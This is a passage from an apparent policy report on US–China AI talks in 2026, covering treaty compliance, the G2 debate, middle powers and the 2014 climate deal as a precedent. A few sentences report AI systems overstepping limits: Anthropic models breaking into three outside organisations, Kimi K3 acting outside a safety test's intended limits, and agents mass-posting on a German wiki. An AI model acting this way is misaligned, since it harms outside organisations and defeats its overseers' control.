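An informal arrangement is also fairly easy to leave. Bunn notes that Ronald Reagan dropped the unratified SALT II agreement on nuclear missiles with only moderate political damage, but found it politically impossible to undo the ratified ABM Treaty. An American president who came to regret the AI dialogue could stop sending people to it. This should reassure Americans who fear being trapped, but it gives Beijing less reason to rely on anything the dialogue produces.

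### The two governments' records

McGuire, the State Department's lead expert on arms control policy toward Russia in the first Trump administration, says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. The article does not list violations, but critics often cite one involving missile exports. In 1992 Beijing promised to follow international guidelines on selling missile technology, and in August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions over missile equipment that Chinese entities had supplied to Pakistan. Beijing denied breaking its promise.

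Chinese officials say that their country honours the arms control treaties it has joined. They also cite its long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. That pledge shows stated policy more than compliance, since outsiders cannot check it and China has never been in a situation that tested it. China fell far short of its Phase One trade promise, which outsiders could check.

McGuire believes that Beijing sees a large gain from catching up with the United States and has little fear of detection or punishment. He wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, so that Beijing would fear that superior American models could expose a breach and help Washington punish it. But a wider gap would also make secret progress more valuable to China, so the temptation to cheat (*G*) could rise along with the chance of detection (*p*) and the punishment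 (*L*). His plan works only if detection and punishment grow faster than the temptation.

Beijing can make its own case about reliability from three American withdrawals:

- **The Iran nuclear deal.** Trump left it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.
- **The Paris Agreement on climate change.** The United States left in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021, and left again in January 2026 after Trump returned to office.
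- **The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.** Washington withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also objected that the treaty did not bind China.

None of these withdrawals was secret, and the INF case began with a Russian violation. But a Chinese official who traded something valuable for an American promise would still lose out if the next president cancelled it. The Iran case is the most worrying for Beijing because the United States withdrew even though Iran was complying with the deal.

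Some historical work supports China's suspicion that Washington uses arms control to protect its lead. Historians with access to newly declassified documents increasingly find that American leaders used negotiations for advantage, according to an article in War on the Rocks. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, reflected Washington's terms rather than an even compromise.

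Dodge's view that the United States obeys agreements too faithfully is compatible with Beijing's view that it walks away from them. The United States usually keeps an agreement's terms while it belongs, then leaves openly. Inspection does nothing to prevent such a withdrawal, but a required notice period would help by giving the other side time to adjust. Each government could also favor steps that remain useful if its partner leaves, such as a better test for its own models.

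Neither country's record is reason enough to refuse all cooperation. Another article in War on the Rocks questions the common view that countries must settle past cheating before they can cooperate again. The two governments would never agree on whose record is worse. But an incident channel needs much less trust than a limit on models. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system is based on shared vulnerabilities and does not require the two countries to trust each other first.

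### What a perfect record would prove

Even if both governments kept every promise they made in the SI Dialogue, supporters could be wrong to call it a success, because the promises might have been easy to keep. Downs and colleagues illustrate this problem with a school board member who attends concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras that rehearse less switched to easier music.

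Governments also choose what to attempt. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut much deeper than 37%.

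Early nuclear agreements look shallow by this standard. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Later agreements required much larger cuts, but the Soviet Union was changing so much by then that it might have reduced its forces anyway.

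Most of what the two governments have announced on AI is also shallow. They promised to meet and to open a channel, which requires little of them and doesn't interfere with any company's plans. Perfect compliance would not show that they could keep a promise to hold back a profitable model, because only a promise that stops a government from doing something it wants to do tests whether deeper cooperation is possible. Shallow promises still have some value, since a promise to warn of an incident can prevent harm.

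### Whether promises make a country relax

American critics of arms control have long argued that agreements lull democracies into neglecting their defences. In 1963, when the Senate was considering a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, General Maxwell Taylor said the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared a "euphoria in the West" that would reduce vigilance. Michael Krepon recounts this history in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

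The result was closer to the opposite. The Chiefs recommended "safeguards", the Senate demanded them, and the United States then conducted more than 700 underground nuclear tests. Henry Kissinger later answered a similar objection to SALT by saying the real question was "whether we can trust ourselves". He thought it unreasonable to keep up tension with Moscow merely so that Americans would pay for weapons they needed anyway.

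In a chapter of *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, eds., 1987), Sean Lynn-Jones studied whether arms control agreements lulled Americans or stimulated them to do more. The volume's evidence contradicts the idea that agreements led the United States to spend less on defence, and *Foreign Affairs* summed it up as "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had an obvious interest in the answer, commissioned the book.

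Other historical work suggests why an agreement might stimulate defence spending. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) finds that Washington kept improving its nuclear forces during arms control partly to reassure allies and critics at home. Leaders also bought weapons to bargain with. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, an Arms Control Association article, reports that some analysts link the ABM Treaty to Congress's earlier decision to fund a missile defence system, but doubts that such spending reliably produces agreements.

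Dodge offers the best evidence for the opposing view. After the Cold War, the United States stopped testing, cut its nuclear forces and delayed new ones, while China later began a major build-up. But the Soviet Union's collapse had removed the main reason for American spending, so treaties may have had little influence on these American decisions. Dodge also says that adversaries pursue their military plans with minimal regard for what the United States does. If so, American restraint did little to cause their build-ups, though it may have left the United States less prepared for them.

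Another reason for caution in applying these findings to AI is that small water companies have no lobby comparable to the Cold War's generals and weapons makers, who had a strong interest in telling Congress that a treaty had not ended the danger. After an AI agreement, military budgets could keep rising while hospitals and utilities postponed the work that would protect them.

### What the governments did around the 2026 talks

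The US government kept up its pressure on China. It made the distillation accusations 12 days before the September talks in New York and tightened the chip controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Both steps addressed competition with China, and neither suggests that American officials believed the talks had resolved it.

Trump already opposed AI regulation before the September summit, so the meeting probably just gave him another argument against protection at home. He said afterward that China agreed with leaving AI alone, which sounds like complacency because it treats the rival's agreement as a reason to do nothing.

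There is less evidence from Beijing. It is working on safeguards for AI agents and is reportedly interested in restricting foreign access to its best models. Neither looks like complacency, but the arrival of more dangerous models would explain both at least as well as the talks would.

Companies show few signs of relaxing either. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown to improve safety, but in the same essay he said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the alert system would have little effect on the competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

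The September agreement is less than three months old, and the governments have promised too little for anyone to relax much. The risk of complacency will grow if the incident channel starts working. A utility that expects Beijing to report a runaway Chinese model might spend less on monitoring its own network, which would leave it badly exposed the first time no warning came.

Congress could borrow the approach of 1963 and pair any AI pledge with money for testing Chinese models and protecting essential services. It would have to choose the measures carefully, because the underground tests of the 1960s guarded against complacency but also kept the nuclear arms race going. Fixing a water company's software, by contrast, would protect Americans whether or not China kept its word and would give Beijing little reason to feel threatened.

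## The G2 idea and other countries' fear of exclusion

Congress can spend money to protect Americans in case a promise between the United States and China fails. Other governments face the same dangers from American and Chinese models but have no say in what the two countries promise each other. The worry about being excluded is older than AI, and people usually discuss it in terms of the "G2", or Group of Two, the idea that the United States and China should settle world problems between themselves.

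### From Bergsten's proposal to Trump's post

The American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed a G2 in 2005. He expected the United States and China to become the only two economic superpowers, and thought progress on international economic problems would require them to cooperate. Tang (2025) reports in *Trump’s seemingly offhand reference to a ‘G2’ hands status to China* that Bergsten never meant the G2 to replace the G7 or the G20, or to "dictate to the rest of the world".

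Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, suggested a broader version of the G2 idea in Beijing in January 2009. He wanted the two presidents to meet informally and regularly to discuss subjects including Iran, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and tension between India and Pakistan. When Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, issued a joint statement that November supporting better relations between India and Pakistan, India's foreign ministry replied that no third country had a role to play.

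China's premier, Wen Jiabao, rejected the G2 twice that year. At a summit with European leaders in May, he called the view that China and the United States would manage the world alone "baseless and wrong". In November he told Obama that all nations should decide global issues, according to The Star's *‘Not enthusiastic’* (2025).

Trump revived the term on 30 October 2025, just before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea. "The G2 will be convening shortly," he wrote in capital letters. He and his Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, both used the term after the meeting, but Trump did not explain what he meant by it.

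### Why Beijing wants the status without the label

A reporter from an Indian news service asked China's Foreign Ministry the next day whether the two countries were forming a G2. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said they could jointly shoulder their responsibilities as major countries, and that China would keep practising "true multilateralism". The Pioneer's *China welcomes Trump’s G-2 remark* (2025) presented this as a favourable reaction, while Tang emphasised that Guo had kept to Beijing's usual line. Both readings are fair, because Guo accepted a joint role for the two countries without calling it a G2. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Busan meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi calls the two countries the world's "two leading economies".

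Da Wei, who directs an international security centre at Tsinghua University, told The Star that the term "G2" has "a strong hegemonic undertone". He expects India and Brazil to resent any suggestion that two countries dominate world affairs, which would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries. Yu Jie of Chatham House, a British think tank, says a G2 role would also bring China extra responsibilities and draw it into other countries' conflicts. Being treated as the United States' equal has neither drawback, and Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders probably welcomed Trump's remark in private.

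American officials remember this differently. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who worked on Asia policy in Biden's White House, told Tang that China had embraced the term and that Washington dropped it because allies disliked it. Kurt Campbell, Biden's deputy secretary of state, said China had used the idea to make its neighbours feel insecure. These accounts are compatible with Wen's speeches if Beijing rejected the term in public but let its neighbours conclude that Washington now treated China as an equal.

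Beijing has handled AI the same way. When Guo announced the new dialogue on 19 May 2026, he described China and the United States as two major AI powers, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A month later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation, which Xi launched in July. A Chinese expert featured in the newsletter AI Safety in China that May said AI governance must not become a closed club and must include the Global South.

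### How other countries responded in 2026

Europe set out its position a week before the September summit. In a speech on 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, warned that advanced models could enable hacking on a scale "we never thought possible". Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (2026) reports that she promised to work with Canada, Britain and other "like-minded partners" on testing models, verification and early warning. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission also promises to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss slowing the pace of development.

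Eight EU member states then backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. The economist Alicia García Herrero wrote on 25 September that these appeals "fell on deaf ears" at the Trump–Xi summit. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), she fears a world in which a G2 manages its own incidents, Washington and Beijing each lead a group of friendly countries, and Brussels regulates products it doesn't make.

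The evidence that Japan and India are worried is less direct. Rapp-Hooper said the term "G2" is received very badly in Japan, India and Australia because people there take it to mean that Washington is deferring to China in Asia. But she is a former American official, and she was talking about Trump's post in 2025, before the AI dialogue existed. Japan, South Korea and Australia have since tied themselves more closely to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supply chains for AI, chips and minerals.

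ORF Middle East, an arm of the New Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, complains that the May summit postponed or left out the governance of frontier models, safety thresholds and the spread of open-weight models. It expects the two leaders to keep setting the pace while middle powers compete for supplies and access.

The United States and China have both offered AI partnerships to developing countries. Southeast Asia is increasingly a focus of these efforts, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), and 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, accepted Chinese partnerships in July. Developing countries may not have a seat in the talks, but they have some room to bargain while the two powers compete for partners.

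### Fears that events have borne out

Other countries have no part in the forum or the incident channel, and the published terms don't oblige the US or China to warn anyone else. Yet the known victims of this year's incidents include organisations in Germany, Australia and South Korea. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 times on the German software wiki alone.

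The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could affect allies even more directly. Japan and South Korea host American troops and air defences. AsiaOne's report gives two wordings from Bessent, and the broader one requires a human to take part in "any" military decision. If that wording is accurate, the understanding could change how quickly those defences respond to a missile heading for Seoul, but no South Korean official was present when Trump and Xi discussed it.

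Countries also face pressure to choose a side, but it comes from the US–China rivalry, not from the talks. In August, China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the US State Department had drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that any country joining Beijing's coalition would be shut out of Washington's. Kazakhstan, which has important minerals, had joined both. In June, the G7 had discussed limiting access to American models to "trusted partners", according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates* (2026).

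### Fears that remain predictions

Washington and Beijing have published no AI rule that other countries must follow. Their promises so far concern their own meetings and warnings.

A US–China deal on chips could hurt other countries. For example, Washington might let China buy more advanced chips in return for a safety pledge, and buyers in India or the Gulf would then wait longer for theirs. ORF Middle East thinks the May summit already moved toward this kind of deal, because it dealt with computing power and left governance vague. But the US trade representative said chip controls were not part of the September talks, and after Shenzhen, Ng still listed chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes.

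Taiwan has the most to lose if Washington trades away an ally's or partner's security. Xi raised AI and Taiwan at the same meeting in Shenzhen, where, according to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Presidents of both parties have used nearly the same words for decades, so this was not a new concession, and Beijing has long wanted the stronger word "oppose". An analysis in The African Mirror argues that a formal concession is less of a danger than Taiwan becoming one item in a larger private bargain.

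Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump to base arms sales to Taiwan on the island's needs and American law, and not to use them as leverage with Beijing. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on such sales. If Washington delayed an arms package in the weeks before an AI meeting and approved it afterwards, Taiwan would have much stronger grounds to suspect a link, though the timing could still be a coincidence.

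The last prediction is a two-country veto, in which Washington and Beijing privately agree that neither wants outside limits on its companies, then block every wider proposal. So far only Washington has done the blocking, and it started before the dialogue did. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, whereas Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. China risks little by taking Xi's position while Washington can be relied on to refuse, so nobody knows what Beijing would do if a strict global rule had a chance of passing.

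### What other countries lose if the two do not talk

Other countries would not gain a place in AI negotiations if the United States and China refused to talk, and they could be in more danger. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) points out that models from both countries have misbehaved. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. If American officials described a better way to contain a model and Moonshot adopted it, a bank in Seoul would be safer even though South Korea had not taken part in the talks.

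The rivalry itself also harms other countries. The American chip restrictions of November reach data centres in third countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Washington imposed them without a bargain with Beijing. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups from the September summit could help stop disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

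These are good reasons for other governments to want the talks, but they don't justify keeping those governments uninformed. A bargain between two countries can also shift a danger to others instead of removing it. In 1986 Washington and Moscow discussed removing Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe while leaving 100 warheads in Soviet Asia, within range of Japan and China. Japan objected, and the INF Treaty of 1987 banned the missiles everywhere. In an AI equivalent, the United States and China would each promise to keep their AI agents out of the other's power grid but make no such promise about other countries' grids.

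### Briefings, a narrow agenda and open results

The United States has a mixed record of briefing its allies. In July 1971, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, learned of Richard Nixon's planned visit to China only minutes before Nixon announced it, and the shock damaged Japanese trust for years. During the missile talks of the 1980s, by contrast, American officials met regularly with NATO allies in a special consultative group. Briefing allies before a meeting lets them object while the wording can still change, rather than only adjust to the result.

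American officials could show Japan and South Korea any draft wording on military AI from the talks, and Chinese officials could do the same for their partners. But each extra briefing makes a leak more likely, and an ally may use what it hears to lobby for its chip companies. Briefings also do little for countries such as Kenya or Indonesia, which are not treaty allies of either power.

The two governments could also restrict the agenda to their own conduct, such as how they test models and when they report incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, which largely determine what other countries can buy or use. A narrower agenda would make a market deal less likely but wouldn't prevent one, because the same presidents could still discuss chips and Taiwan separately.

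A country's limits on its own conduct can also affect other countries. If Beijing promised to stop releasing open-weight models above a certain level of hacking skill, the pledge would bind only Chinese companies, but businesses in Nairobi or Jakarta that depend on free Chinese models would lose access to the newest ones. Those businesses should at least hear about such a pledge early enough to plan for it.

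Sharing the results of the talks would help countries that get no briefing. Washington and Beijing could publish their incident reporting form for any government to use. They could also agree that whichever of them sends a warning through the channel will send the same facts to any other country whose networks the AI system has entered. If an American agent got into an Australian system, for instance, Washington would tell Canberra and Beijing at the same time. This would take little extra work, but each government would have to admit its failures to more governments.

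Countries that can join an agreement but not change it may not regard it as their own, as China's response to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty among themselves, then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed within months. China was one of the few that refused. It denounced the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the next year.

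### Whether middle powers can act together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that a group of them can preserve some real choice. Von der Leyen's plan for joint testing and early warning is one version of such cooperation. The G7 could also be a base for it, since its summit this year also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

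Such a group would have some resources of its own. Several members are home to parts of the chip supply chain that both powers need, and Britain already tests frontier models. García Herrero notes that the EU's AI Act provides for model evaluation and incident reporting, but doubts that these provisions matter much, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to use the Act. That seems too pessimistic about incident reporting. The Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, so the EU can demand a report from OpenAI even if the White House opposes the Act.

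Getting the members to agree would be harder. A country that depends on American chips and security has reason to avoid a dispute with Washington, and the State Department's draft letter threatened consequences for working with Beijing. India and Brazil may want cheap open models more than strict limits on them. The phrase "like-minded partners" is also exclusive, and a club of Europeans, Canadians and Japanese could again leave out Kenya or Indonesia.

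As a modest first step, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and any other willing government could share the incident reports they receive from companies. They would not need permission from the US or China, and comparing reports might help them notice that the same AI agent had entered networks in several countries. They would still miss many incidents involving open-weight models, because someone who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital would not report it.

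## The 2014 US–China climate announcement as a precedent

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014, after talks that included no other countries. Thirteen months later, nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, calls the Beijing announcement "the single most important event" behind the agreement. If Stern is right, a US–China deal on AI might also make a wider agreement easier to reach.

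### From Copenhagen to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for rich countries only. The US Senate opposed any treaty that exempted China, and China refused binding limits for developing countries. This deadlock remained in December 2009, when leaders met in Copenhagen to agree on a successor to the protocol.

On the last day of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, Obama walked unannounced into a meeting between China's premier, Wen Jiabao, and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. In *Todd Stern* (2019), a Georgetown University interview, Stern recalls standing behind Obama while the leaders argued for up to an hour. China agreed to submit its pledge internationally and to let other countries discuss its emissions reports. But most governments had no part in writing the deal, and because so many objected, the conference only "took note" of it instead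 of adopting it.

Stern's counterpart was Xie Zhenhua, vice chairman of the commission that writes China's five-year plans. When they first met in March 2009, Stern suggested that climate could become a "positive pillar" of a difficult relationship. They went on to meet more than 100 times, visit each other's home towns and attend a baseball game in Chicago.

Their first big result came in June 2013, when Obama and Xi agreed in California to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful warming gases used in air conditioners. The two countries would do this through the Montreal Protocol, an existing treaty that protects the ozone layer.

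In January 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what to do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the 2015 Paris conference together. Stern liked the idea but doubted that Beijing would want to be seen beside Washington, since China usually negotiated alongside other developing countries. That February, the public *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014) said only that the two governments would share information about their post-2020 plans.

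Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* reconstructs the private talks from interviews with Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser. Chinese leaders were at first interested but not eager. Obama wrote to Xi in March, and in June his administration proposed a rule to cut power plant emissions by 30% by 2030, which showed Beijing that he was serious. In July Chinese officials still thought a deal might have to wait until 2015. Obama wrote again in early September, and later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli told him that Xi had decided to go ahead.

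The two sides negotiated for nine months without a leak, and the Chinese side gave its numbers only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030 but learned that the Communist Party's top leaders had already approved 2030 as the date. They instead pressed Beijing to publish an internal goal for non-fossil energy. China agreed the day before the summit, and in return got wording that kept the duties of rich and developing countries distinct.

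This account comes mostly from Americans, who had reason to stress their own initiative, but Eckersley's *Rethinking leadership* also credits Washington with the idea.

The Public Papers of the Presidents (2014) give the targets:

- **United States:** cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025.
- **China:** reach a peak in carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, try to do so earlier, and raise the non-fossil share of primary energy to around 20% by 2030.

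In the 2014 announcement, China agreed for the first time to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, China's energy goal required 800–1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity, close to total US generating capacity. The US target required cutting emissions about twice as fast after 2020 as before.

The presidents went further in September 2015. In their *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), they backed a stronger system for reporting emissions, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Obama reaffirmed a $3 billion pledge to help poorer countries, and Xi announced a Chinese fund of ¥20 billion, or about $3.1 billion. Stern says the two delegations were still wrestling with each other two days before the Paris conference ended. The conference adopted the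 agreement on 12 December.

### How a deal between two countries could help 196 agree

C2ES's *The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* (2016) points out that for years each country had used the other's inaction as an excuse for not doing more. A joint announcement took that excuse away from both at once. But opponents soon found other arguments. American conservatives said that China had promised to do nothing until 2030, and Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, planned to attack the power plant rule.

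The two targets also offered a way to resolve the argument that had blocked agreement at Copenhagen. The United States would reduce its total emissions, while China, which was poorer and growing faster, would first stop its emissions from rising. Other governments could see that the largest rich country and the largest developing country had both accepted this compromise.

The announcement also put pressure on other countries. It became harder for India to deflect pressure by pointing to China. Jairam Ramesh, an Indian politician and experienced climate negotiator, said that the announcement "raises the bar for other nations". Xie reportedly remarked that if even the US and China could agree, there were "no issues too difficult to solve" (RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024)).

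In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, Milkoreit uses the idea of a "k-group" to explain why two countries could matter so much. A k-group is the smallest group of countries that can provide enough of a shared benefit for each member to gain from cooperating. Milkoreit uses 55% of world emissions as a rough threshold. In 2015 China produced about 25% and the United States 13%. Adding the European Union's 10% and India's 7% raised the total from 38% to 55%. Each new member also made cooperation more attractive to the others by taking on part of the work.

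### Whether the announcement caused the Paris Agreement

The announcement's influence is clearest in the wording of later UN climate texts. Climate treaties had long said that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". The announcement added "in light of different national circumstances", and Eckersley finds the same phrase in the Lima conference's decision a month later and in the Paris Agreement.

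But the agreement's basic design is older than the Beijing announcement. At Warsaw in November 2013, governments had decided that each country would choose its own target and file it in 2015. The United States had proposed this approach because it would avoid a vote in the Senate. So although more than 180 countries had filed targets by the time the Paris conference opened, many would probably have done so without the announcement. The two presidents had hoped for targets by the end of March 2015, but China itself did not file until the end of June.

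Within weeks, China's negotiators at Lima also went back to defending a strict division between rich and developing countries. Eckersley finds that they began working closely with the Americans to broker compromises only in the last days at Paris.

There are also good reasons to credit other factors for the Paris Agreement. In *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues consider it "highly implausible" that governments would have agreed in 2015 without a chair to organise and mediate, as France did. AICGS's *Transatlantic Climate Diplomacy* describes an unplanned division of labour in which the United States worked on China while the EU built other coalitions. Wind and solar power had also become much cheaper, so ambitious targets cost less.

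Governments rejected the Copenhagen deal in 2009 and accepted the Paris Agreement six years later, although both had nearly the same core of voluntary pledges and a system for reviewing them. By 2015 the US and China were cooperating more closely, but renewable energy was also cheaper, the hosts were better, and governments remembered the failure at Copenhagen. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

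Dialogue Earth's *Trump's victory may force climate leadership role onto China* argues that a Paris agreement would have been impossible without the commitment of the two largest emitters. That is convincing, but the United States and China could have shown their commitment in separate announcements. The joint announcement probably made success at Paris more likely and the final bargaining easier. Stern's description of it as the "single most important event" is plausible, though he had a stake in it.

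### What became of the targets

China is likely to meet its targets. Non-fossil sources supplied almost 20% of its energy by 2024, six years early, and its carbon dioxide emissions roughly levelled off in 2024 and 2025, although confirming a peak will take several more years. US emissions in 2024 were only about 20% below the 2005 level, which left little chance of reaching 26% by 2025.

China's pledge was also easier to keep. On the day of the announcement, the White House predicted that China's emissions would peak before 2030. The Chinese government already wanted cleaner air, more secure energy supplies and an economy less dependent on heavy industry. The pledge was therefore fairly shallow, in Downs and colleagues' terms.

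The American pledge depended on who was president. Congress would not pass a climate law, so Obama relied on regulations that a successor could undo. David Victor, a political scientist, wondered at the time whether this was an American agreement or just Obama's. In his first term, Trump cancelled the power plant rule and withdrew from the Paris Agreement. Even so, Stern says in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)* that the power sector met the rule's goal. Cheap natural gas was already replacing coal, and utilities kept switching without the rule.

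The first American withdrawal damaged the Paris Agreement but did not destroy it. The US pledge had made up about 20% of the global cuts expected under the agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Paris Agreement*. Other large emitters publicly recommitted, and by Milkoreit's figures China, the EU, India, Russia and Japan together accounted for half of world emissions. But Washington had pushed hardest for open reporting, so Beijing now faced less pressure to accept it. After Trump won again in 2024, Stern expected US–China climate cooperation to continue mainly among states, cities and outside experts.

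The narrower HFC understanding has lasted better. It helped produce a binding amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, which both countries later joined. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with votes from both parties, partly because American chemical companies had replacement gases to sell.

### How closely AI resembles climate change

| | Climate in 2014 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
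| Countries that matter | The two produced over a third of emissions | The two train nearly all frontier models |
| Measurement | Tonnes of gas, estimated largely from fuel use | No agreed unit of capability or safety |
| Speed | Targets 11 and 16 years away | A capability gap of about 6–9 months |
| Military value | Little to gain from emitting more | Large, especially in hacking |
| Benefits at home | Cleaner air and new industries | Fewer accidents, but costly delays for companies |
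| Hope of winning outright | None | American leaders talk of a race that one side will win |

An AI deal looks easier than a climate deal because it needs fewer countries. The United States and China could cover most frontier AI development by themselves, whereas their climate targets left nearly two thirds of global emissions untouched. But depending on only two countries also makes an AI deal more fragile. If either government left an agreement to limit frontier models, no other countries could replace it the way China and the EU partly did for the United States on climate.

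Climate agreements can also do some good even if they partly fail, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. A country that makes only three quarters of its promised cut still reduces that damage. But if nine developers obey a ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models and a tenth publishes one, criminals can download it, and most of the benefit of the others' restraint is lost. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Sheehan's "safety in parallel" is less vulnerable to it.

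Climate change was slow enough to allow for long negotiations. Stern and Xie needed nine months to agree on the announcement, which is at least as long as the current gap between US and Chinese AI capabilities. A capability limit based on the strongest model at the start of such a negotiation could be obsolete by the end. A promise to test each new model before release would stay relevant for longer, because it doesn't depend on how capable today's models are.

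Visible smog gave Beijing domestic reasons to make a climate deal. Goodell cites a study that linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010, and burning less coal would reduce both smog and carbon emissions. AI accidents have done much less harm so far, so neither government faces the kind of public anger that smog caused, though one serious accident could change that.

The biggest difference between climate and AI is the hope of winning. A country that ignores its climate target saves some money, but it doesn't gain the power to dominate its rival, and it suffers from the warming too. Bessent talks as though winning the AI race would bring that power.

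### What an AI announcement could borrow

The most useful idea to copy is that each country chooses its own promise, which can differ from the other's, and the two announce them together. For example, Washington could promise that American companies will test their closed models for hacking ability before release, and Beijing could promise that Chinese companies will do the same testing before they publish a model's weights. Each promise would fit the country's own industry, and neither government would have to accept the other's laws.

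This approach would work less well for limits on AI capability. The 2014 announcement let China's emissions grow for up to 16 years because China was still catching up economically. An equivalent AI deal would let Chinese developers catch up while American ones slowed down, which is what Washington most wants to prevent. But Salib argues that China would refuse a deal that kept it behind.

A joint announcement on AI would weaken the excuse that the other side is doing nothing. If China publicly committed to testing, American AI executives would find it harder to blame China for their haste. The announcement would not stop them from racing one another, just as the climate announcement did not win over the Senate.

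The two climate deals also give a reason to limit an AI announcement to US and Chinese conduct. At Copenhagen, five leaders wrote terms for everyone and presented them at the last minute. The Beijing negotiators also kept their talks secret, but the targets they announced applied only to their own countries, and everyone else had a year to respond.

Even a well-made announcement might not lead to an AI version of the Paris Agreement. By November 2014, governments had spent three years negotiating under a mandate to reach a climate agreement by the end of 2015, so the two presidents could add momentum to those talks. No global negotiation on AI has a comparable mandate and deadline. For now, an AI announcement would have to be justified by its effect on American and Chinese developers alone.

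## Bilateral talks compared with multilateral forums

Several multilateral forums discuss the dangers of frontier AI, but none is negotiating limits on it. A government that wants international cooperation has to decide which work to pursue in those forums and which in US–China talks.

### The forums as they stand in December 2026

The United Nations has two bodies that deal only with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio, has 40 experts who assess evidence but make no rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all member states, as well as companies and civil society, but cannot bind any of them. It held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented a report it had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Dialogue's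 latest result is an 18-page summary that its co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The next session is scheduled for 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

The United States and China both take part, but the United States does so reluctantly. It voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 and, according to Brookings, sent working-level officials to the Geneva session.

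The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, a briefing that produced no rules.

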